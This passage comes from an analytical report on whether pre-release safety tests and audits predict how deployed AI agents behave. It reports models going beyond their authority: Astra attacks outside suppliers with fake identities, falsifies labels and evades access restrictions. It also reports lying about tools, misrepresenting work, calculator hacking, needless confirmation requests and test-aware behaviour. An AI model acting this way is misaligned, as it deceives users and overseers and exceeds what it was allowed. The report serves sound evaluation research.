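| Patients write, several messages | 64% | −19 points |
| Real users give the final answer | 34% | −30 points |

The drop in score attributed to each assumption depends on the order in which a researcher relaxes them. Suppose that doctors writing several messages would have scored 90% (an invented figure, because the example does not include that condition). If the researcher changes the number of messages first, the score falls by five points, and switching to the patients' wording then lowers it by another 26. In the table's order, the wording lowers the score by 12 points and the number of messages lowers it by 19. The total drop is 31 points either way, but the order changes which problem looks worse.

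In any single order, the changes add up exactly to the gap. Testing each assumption separately against the original benchmark and adding up the results gives only an approximation. In the example, that would give 12 + 5 = 17 points instead of 31, because patients' wording and long conversations together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging over every possible order would solve the problem, but it requires measuring every combination of assumptions, or 32 conditions for five assumptions. Raman and colleagues want only a rough ranking, and they suggest concluding that an assumption matters if its contribution is large in several orders.

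They call the first two assumptions task assumptions because samples of real conversations are enough to test them. A better benchmark could remove them. They attribute the last 30 points to outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with the model's answers. No benchmark that tests the model alone can measure these. The 30 points are what remained after subtraction, so they may include other differences between the last two conditions, and a bank cannot use one medical trial to predict the size of its own gap. That gap will also depend on what the bank's agent does. If the agent only advises customers about a suspected scam, the outcome depends on whether they listen. Their judgement matters less, and the harness matters more, when the agent blocks the transfer itself.

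### Missing cases, leaked cases and substituted models

Benchmark cases usually start fresh, whereas an agent in a bank may pick up a task after hours of earlier actions, some of them mistaken. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 scenarios in which the record already contains three harmful actions and the model has to choose the next one from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral prompt, the strongest aligned models chose an unsafe option less than 4% of the time. When the prompt included one more sentence telling them to stay consistent with the strategy in the record, the rate rose to between 91% and 98%. An operator could easily write a sentence like that for innocent reasons. A benchmark whose cases all begin with a clean record would miss this problem, although the figures may exaggerate the danger because real agents have more than four options,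 including asking for help.

Another problem is that a model may have seen the test cases in training. It may then have learned the right responses to those cases but little about similar ones. According to its launch post for Astra, OpenAI had this concern about its cybersecurity tests, which use publicly known software flaws, so it built a new version using flaws from June to August 2026. It also wrote two of its alignment tests after Astra finished training. In one, the agent encounters a warning or an access restriction while working, and OpenAI counts any attempt to get around it as a failure. Astra failed in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. Astra cannot have memorised those cases, although its training may have included similar ones.

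Answers can also leak during the test, when a model with web access finds them online. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after improved detection found 11 more solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight of the 11 problems, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Sometimes the tested model is not the one that users get. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version later entered the ranking at around 32nd. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch.

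Testing variants privately and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if each variant is tested fairly. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences, not safety, but a developer could select among variants on a safety benchmark in the same way. To rule this out, a reader needs to know how many variants the developer tested and whether the published score belongs to the released one.

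### Evaluation awareness

Even when a benchmark tests the right model on realistic cases, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought. Researchers also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations, or ask the model to sort transcripts into tests and real use.

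Measured by the last method, models were already fairly good at recognising evaluations in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, counted mentions in Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI published the results. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rate depends heavily on the test. In simulations that OpenAI built from its staff's coding tasks, Astra's rate was 9.6%.

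Anthropic reports similar trends. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more voiced awareness of being tested than in earlier models, and its card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports hints of awareness and a tendency to reason about grading, with only modest effects on behaviour. The unofficial summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives a rate of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, based on the model's internal activations.

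These numbers are a poor basis for ranking models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of awareness in open models and found that the results barely correlated. A model's belief about the purpose of a test may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief that its abilities are being tested from a belief that its willingness to refuse is being tested, and links the first belief to compliance. A model that thinks a harmful request is a chemistry exam question might answer it to get a good mark, and the test would then make the model look less safe than it is.

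To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness, for example by telling the model whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built for such research, which produces a marker in its output when it takes a prompt for a test. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Because the researchers built the link between awareness and behaviour into this model, the experiment is evidence about the method, not about ordinary models.

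The other way is activation steering. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to awareness, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. The summary of the Mythos Preview card describes the same pattern, and adds that even with awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

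Anthropic considers two explanations for the Opus result. The model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, in which case the tests overstate its safety. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real misuse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises a third possibility. The steering direction can overlap with the one that governs refusal, so subtracting it might make the model refuse less even if awareness plays no part. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared its steering with random directions, which had no such effect, but a random direction would not overlap with refusal in the same way. Steering therefore has a real effect on measured safety, though a fairly small one in the Claude models, and the cause remains unsettled.

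A rough calculation shows how much test awareness could affect a measured failure rate. If a model suspects a test in 41.1% of runs, never fails in those runs, and would otherwise have failed in them as often as in the rest, its true failure rate is 1 / (1 − 0.411), or about 1.7, times the measured rate. A bank could allow for an error of that size. But the calculation assumes that the model voices every suspicion, and OpenAI says Astra's reasoning has become less revealing. If a model recognised every test silently, its measured failure rate would put no limit on its failure rate in use.

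In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time to test it. OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated much like tests it saw in training.

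### What only a test can do

Tests before release have these weaknesses, but unlike observation of real use, they can provoke rare and severe behaviour before it hurts anyone and change one condition while holding the others fixed.

AISI tested Astra in difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the agent appeared to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool and website. Astra sometimes attacked suppliers of open-source software, which were outside the exercise. In some runs, it first created fake identities and made honest contributions to a project to win the developers' trust. According to OpenAI's card, this behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The simulation measured the effect of this wording without the dozens of real attacks that would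 have been needed to learn it from real use.

AISI cautions that the simulation may not show how Astra would behave in a real environment. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes identified errors in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results exaggerate the danger. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

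A government institute also chooses different things to measure. OpenAI and the UK government's AISI both tested whether agents exceed their authority in difficult hacking exercises, but their tests ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, an agent working on a nearly impossible exercise could cheat by breaking into a neighbouring service. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that service in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in AISI's test, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. A bank that had read only OpenAI's results could have concluded that Astra no longer exceeded its authority in such exercises.

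Outside testers depend on the developer for access, which can be limited. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared awareness rates with those of the older GPT-5.5. AISI notes that it tested a small set of behaviours and could have missed others.

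## Checking pre-release predictions against real use

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts deployed behaviour is to turn its result into a forecast, release the model and measure the same behaviour in use. Most safety benchmarks don't allow this because their failure rates are not estimates of how often a model will fail on ordinary requests, so data collected after release can't prove them wrong.

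In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who all work at OpenAI, describe a method that does produce forecasts and report how well it worked on four models in the company's GPT-5 series.

### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with an unreleased model. Suppose a ChatGPT user spends three messages planning a holiday and then asks what it will cost. The simulation keeps the conversation through that question, deletes the old model's answer, and has the unreleased model answer instead. The full procedure has five steps.

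1. Sample. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to each message and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Audit. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Forecast. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each category of misbehaviour, and a grader model applies them to the new replies. The share of replies in a category is the forecast of its prevalence after release.
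5. Compare. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real replies.

The inputs are close to those in real use, which removes one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks. The model also has fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but almost all conversations from traditional evaluations. The main simplification is that the new model writes only one reply, so the simulation doesn't capture how users would react to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

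The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violence, and the rest were mostly forms of misalignment, such as lying about the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the production results.

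A forecast's error factor is the larger of p/r and r/p, where p is the predicted rate and r is the realised rate, so a perfect forecast has an error factor of 1. If the realised rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 in 100,000 both have an error factor of 1.5. The median error factor across all the forecasts was also 1.5.

### How good the forecasts were

Developers often want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common with a new model. Williams and colleagues compared how well deployment simulation and the challenging-prompt evaluations in OpenAI's system cards predict this. The challenging prompts come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Nine categories appear in both methods, which gives 27 comparisons over three model changes. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction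 correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Over all 27, deployment simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The gap between 92% and 54% is based on only 13 comparisons. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response in the tests, so the tests predicted no change each time. Failing to detect any change in extremism is a real weakness, but the comparison counts it three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 comparisons come from GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers did not know the outcome. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two right.

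Judging forecasts only on categories that changed a lot is also a problem because nobody knows before release which ones those will be. A risk officer would have to go by the size of the predicted change. In six categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of about two or more. Four of the six then moved in the predicted direction and two moved the other way. This check is harder to pass than the paper's, which compares simulated rates for the new and old models, so any bias common to both simulations cancels out.

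The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error factor from assuming GPT-5.2's rate would continue.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error factor, simulation | Error factor, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
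| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled with the new model, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. A developer that had assumed no change would have underestimated the new rate by a factor of three.

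Over all 20 categories, though, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that failure rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues had preregistered (publicly filed in advance) the hypothesis that the forecasts would be more accurate. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error factor in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less. The value of a simulation therefore depends on how much a new release changes, which is partly what the developer wants to find out.

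The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and realised rates on a logarithmic scale. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. Fabricated facts are far more common than extremism in all of these models, so a forecast of no change would also produce a strong correlation.

The second preregistered test compared the simulation with the challenging prompts on the nine shared categories. If the two methods were equally good, the difference in each category could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as much as the observed result did, so p = 24/512, or 0.047.

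This p-value depends on which forecasts and which analysis are used. The researchers filed their original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. Those forecasts did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts gave p = 0.006, but this rose to 0.047 after the researchers corrected an error in how they had converted the challenging-prompt scores into rates. They also found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse. Both corrections weakened the case for their method, and they state that the 0.047 result is not confirmatory.

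The challenging prompts were also not designed to estimate rates. To use them that way, Williams and colleagues fitted a line through the results of three earlier models in each category. The simulation did better at this task, but that is little evidence about how useful the prompts are for finding severe failures.

### A miss by a factor of 21

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a service that produces a million replies a day, that would mean 352 cases a day instead of the predicted 17. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, because it implied that the new model had nearly eliminated the problem when the rate had tripled.

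To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Call the resulting simulated rate s. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two parts:

p/r = (p/s) × (s/r)

The ratio p/s measures the effect of using conversations from the old model's users instead of the new model's. The ratio s/r measures how unrealistic the simulation is, because it compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in simulation and in production. Across all categories, the change in conversations caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5, so the unrealistic simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error.

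Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the largest errors came from an engineering problem and future forecasts should be better, but confirming this would take forecasts for another release. The two parts of the error can also partly cancel, when one pushes a forecast too high and the other pushes it too low. So a forecast may have been accurate partly by luck, and a more realistic simulation could make some forecasts worse.

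The change in conversations had a small effect. This is encouraging, because people might have used a new model quite differently. However, the models in this series were fairly similar, and a release that added a major new tool could change people's requests much more.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. The researchers' automated audit found the behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. This is only one success, shown in hindsight, and the behaviour was relatively common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 production conversations found no new type of misbehaviour.

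The researchers calculated how much that last result rules out. They assumed that the audit always detects a type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A type that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new types, the chance of missing any that are this common is at most 5%. Twenty cases in 700,000 is about 0.003%, so any new type was probably rarer than that. This bound is about seven times the one from the 3/n rule, because the audit may need ten cases to detect a type. It also relies on the assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten cases, which one past success cannot establish.

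The method is of little use for behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the lower limit in these experiments. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but they have not yet done so.

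### Shared errors and missing users

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. Step 5 therefore compares two graded rates and would miss any error that affects both equally. If the grader missed half of all failures before and after release, the forecast could match the graded rate exactly while the true failure rate was twice as high. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but a reader's ability to find out what share of failures they miss matters more than whether that share is small.

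The problem may get worse because, in the misalignment categories, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, and Astra's is already less revealing than its predecessor's. If a model's chain of thought stopped showing its bad intentions, the predicted and realised rates would both fall. The forecasts would still look accurate, but they would miss more of the behaviour.

The study also leaves out most of the traffic that resembles the bank's. It covers ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, which companies use to build their own products. It also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's employees. A bank would normally reach the model through the API and add its own instructions and tools, so it cannot tell from the published error factors how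 well a forecast would hold for its agent.

Even for ChatGPT, the GPT-5.4 forecast covered only the period from one to three weeks after release. In earlier deployments, rates kept changing after that period, so a forecast that was right at first may be wrong a few months later. For the typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the model's hidden instructions may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

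### Agents and their tools

A chatbot's next reply often needs only the text of the conversation. An agent also needs files, databases and websites, and these have usually changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this, but the model could then do the damage that the test was supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the response to each tool call in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave it access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. They then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the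 simulator lacked this additional information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

That is less reassuring than it looks, because the same model simulated the tools and judged the result, and the researchers tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. A person or a different model might still notice flaws that this judge missed. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 gives somewhat better evidence, since the simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But the study doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 actually misbehaved, so it tests how realistic the simulation of agents is, but not whether its forecasts about them are accurate.

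Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication of the study, but there is some related evidence from Nubank, a digital bank with a large business in Brazil. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested Nubank's AI customer-service agents with a simulator made by Guardrails AI. Most of the researchers work at Nubank, and two work at Guardrails AI. The simulator generates customers who talk to the agent over several turns, as well as the tool responses, instead of replaying old conversations.

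One study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four deployed versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. A grader model checked all the conversations for five problems, including failures to reissue a card. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated strongly with their average scores in production. With only four versions, however, chance alone would put them in the right order one time in 24.

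Nubank then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to screen 29 configurations of the agent's successor, and compared the chosen one with the old version in an A/B test, which assigned customers to either version at random. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. So the simulation helped Nubank find a better configuration. The A/B test cannot show whether the simulation also rejected a better one, because the rejected configurations never reached customers. Completion and satisfaction measure service, so a version that completes more sessions could still make more unauthorised transfers. The simulation also did not test the bank's own software, because the tool responses were invented.

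### Forecasts by outsiders

An outside evaluator can usually pay for access to a model but has no recent user conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, asked whether public conversations could be used instead. They are also at OpenAI and took part in the main study. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let their conversations be published.

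Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 19 categories, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with those in production. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the WildChat prediction is ten failures in 100,000 replies, the real number could be about one or about 110.

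This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since failure rates span four orders of magnitude across categories, but not accurate enough for a bank to set a limit on failures. Typical errors are smaller. In the main study, which tried WildChat on three models, the mean error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

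Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's raw chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the mean error factor in the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The main study found a similar increase on fewer models, from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant. The error for concealed uncertainty grew much more than the average, about threefold, presumably because hidden doubt is hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

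Predictions from public data are least accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others.

The 37 is hard to reconcile with Sheahan and Carroll's other figures. The six categories are among the eight misalignment categories, whose mean error factor was 3.6. An error factor cannot be less than 1, so the six can average at most (8 × 3.6 − 2 × 1)/6, or about 4.5. The 37 must come from a different calculation. Sheahan and Carroll describe it as a ratio of raw errors, and a few extreme cases with very low rates could have produced it. Their likelihood-based score, which is less sensitive to such cases, also shows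 significantly larger errors for the six categories. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that WildChat predicts them worse, but the bank should not base its plans on the 37.

For the bank, this is still the most important result of the WildChat study. An agent that falsely tells a customer it has blocked a stolen card would count as misrepresenting completed work. WildChat contains few tasks like this. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. The gap between WildChat and the bank's agent is also probably wider than the gap measured in the study, because the production data came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are less common than in a product like Codex. Outside forecasts from public chats are therefore least reliable for systems that act on a customer's behalf.

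Outsiders can use public conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that this surprising agreement may arise because both rankings largely reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour specifically. GPT-5.4 and the second model used to check its grading are both from OpenAI, so they may share a preference for OpenAI's style.

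Nobody has compared the WildChat results with production rates for the other companies' models, and only a developer can do this for its own models. WildChat might predict OpenAI's models unusually well, because its conversations came from people using them. Sheahan and Carroll would like developers to test public datasets against their private logs and publish the results. Outsiders would then at least know how much to trust their own forecasts.

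### When a test can replace a live trial

So far the comparison has been between the same measurement before and after release. But operators often change a prompt or a model, see a test score go up, and want to know whether the outcome they care about will improve as well. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, uses the example of a customer-support agent. The test measures how often its replies are correct under company policy. The live outcome is whether the customer's problem stays solved for a week without a human stepping in.

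Even a test that grades replies correctly can fail to predict the live outcome. For example, a new prompt might make replies more correct but so long that customers stop reading them. The operator therefore needs to know whether past changes that improved the test score also improved the live outcome. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, calls this trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where researchers ask whether a drug's effect on a blood marker predicts its effect on survival. A marker can be strongly associated with survival among patients and still poorly predict which drugs save lives.

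Let X be the measured effect of a change on the test score and Y its true effect on the live outcome. An operator willing to accept a risk α of being wrong can use the following rule:

- release the change if P(Y ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α;
- discard it if P(Y > 0 | X) ≤ α;
- otherwise, run a live trial.

These probabilities have to come from past changes for which the operator measured both effects. If the effects follow a joint normal distribution, then for an observed test effect x, the live effect has a standard deviation σ and an expected value of

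m(x) = μ_Y + b(x − μ_X)

where μ_X and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes and b is the slope of the relationship. For α = 10%, the operator releases the change if m(x) is at least 1.28σ.

In Schultzberg's example, the average change raises the test score by 0.5 points and the live outcome by 0.05 points. The true test effects explain 60% of the variance in live effects, and after allowing for noise in the test, b is about 0.093 and σ about 0.216. The threshold is then

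x = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05)/0.093 ≈ 2.94.

The operator would release changes that raise the test score by at least 2.94 points and discard those that lower it by more than 3.02. Only 14% of changes qualify for release and 6% for rejection. The other 80% still need a live trial, although the test is a fairly good predictor.

When the predictor is poor, the rule requires a live trial for everything. Schultzberg applied it to 183 experiments by Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was how many people clicked. The ratings explained about 2% of the variance in the effect on clicks. The threshold for release was 134 points, on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100. Clarity ratings were perhaps never likely to predict clicks, but the example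 shows that a precise test can be almost useless for a particular decision.

Past changes also have to be of the same kind as the new one. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes, where test results don't predict outcomes within either group. One group has higher average effects on both the test and the outcome, so the test appears to explain 81% of the variance when the groups are combined. A bank with a long record of prompt edits should therefore not use that record to justify replacing the model. OpenAI's study covers the right kind of change, but only three instances of it.

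Grading by a language model adds a further risk. In Schultzberg's example, a change improves the share of correct replies by two percentage points, but the grader recognises correct replies three percentage points less often when they are in the new version's style. The measured effect is −0.25 points, and more test cases only make this wrong estimate more precise. The opposite error could occur when GPT-5 Thinking grades its successors. If it missed a larger share of a new model's failures than of an old one's, the new model would look safer both in the simulation and after release.

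Using the rule also removes the evidence that would show when it stops working. Only changes with middling test scores still go through live trials, and nobody measures the outcomes of changes that the rule releases directly. If developers learn to write changes that raise the test score without helping customers, large test gains would be suspicious, but the changes that produce them would skip the trial.

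In Schultzberg's simulation, after the test stopped being a good guide, the rule released about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31% of those did not help or did harm, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. A monitor that watched only the remaining live trials raised an alarm in 1.7% of runs. The remedy is to run live trials on a random sample of the approved changes anyway. With trials on 40% of approved changes, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs. The sample has to be random because staff who choose which changes to check may pick the ones they already doubt and learn little about the rest. The 40% rate applies only to this simulation, and Schultzberg does not determine the best rate.

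OpenAI can in effect check every forecast for a model it releases by measuring again after release. But it also says it has used insights from the simulations to decide on fixes and deployment. If a forecast of bad behaviour leads OpenAI to change or hold back a model, nobody finds out whether the original forecast was right. The record would leave out these alarming forecasts, so it would be better evidence of how often forecasts are falsely reassuring than of how often they are false alarms.

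A bank makes many more small changes than OpenAI makes releases, and it has the customer conversations that OpenAI's study excluded. Before releasing each new version, the bank could replay those conversations with it, using simulated tools, and record the expected failure rates. It could then give a random selection of the approved versions to a small group of customers first, and compare the forecasts with its log of executed actions. A small group would produce too few cases to check the forecasts for rare but serious failures, such as sending money to the wrong account, so the bank would still need tests that provoke them.

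## Periodic audits and certificates

The bank can test its own agent, but it has no right to read the developer's incident log or to ask the engineers why they approved the last release. An auditor may be able to do both. This access is the main advantage of an audit, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how much access the auditor had.

### What an audit examines

An audit can examine a model's outputs, a deployed system or an organisation's practices. To audit outputs, the auditor sends requests to the model and grades the replies, much as a benchmark does. An audit of a deployed system also covers the harness, the filters and the permissions. For the bank, this would mean auditing the agent as it will handle real accounts. To audit practices, the auditor checks whether the organisation has sensible rules and follows them.

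Suppliers of business software often show customers reports and certificates about their practices. A common one is the SOC 2 report, which evaluates an organisation's internal controls over security, availability and privacy, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal*. Another is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To earn it, a company must show that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and reviews how it manages them.

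Neither document gives much information about what an agent will do. Suppose the agent's supplier has a rule that a manager must approve every change to the agent's instructions. The auditor picks 25 changes from the past year, finds an approval for each one, and the supplier passes. But a manager may have approved an instruction that leads the agent to refund fees it should have charged, and the auditor's test would not detect that. Other changes may also lack approval. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, 25 clean cases rule out only a rate of missing approvals above about 11%.

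ISO/IEC 42001 is specifically about AI, but it sets no maximum failure rate for an agent, so two companies could hold the same certificate and run agents that behave very differently.

Certificates of this kind can still support other evidence. The bank may want to rely on a log of executed actions that the supplier stores, but the log is only useful if nobody can edit it without being noticed. A SOC 2 auditor can check who has access to stored records.

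Brundage and colleagues call treating a finding about one part as a finding about the whole an abstraction error, and they describe four ways to make it. An auditor might examine the developer's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one that only staff can use. The system might change after the audit, for instance when the developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter. Components that are safe separately might be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat completes them in small steps as an agent. And a company might protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

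### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The levels are meant to make clear how far readers can trust a finding. Much of the difference between levels is in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view.

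| Level | Access | What the auditor still has to assume | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself is true | The audited system has no glaring problems that standard tests would reveal |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; interviews with staff in several departments | The sampled areas are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this product |
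| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model; the right to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed large training runs, and its main safety claims are very probably true |
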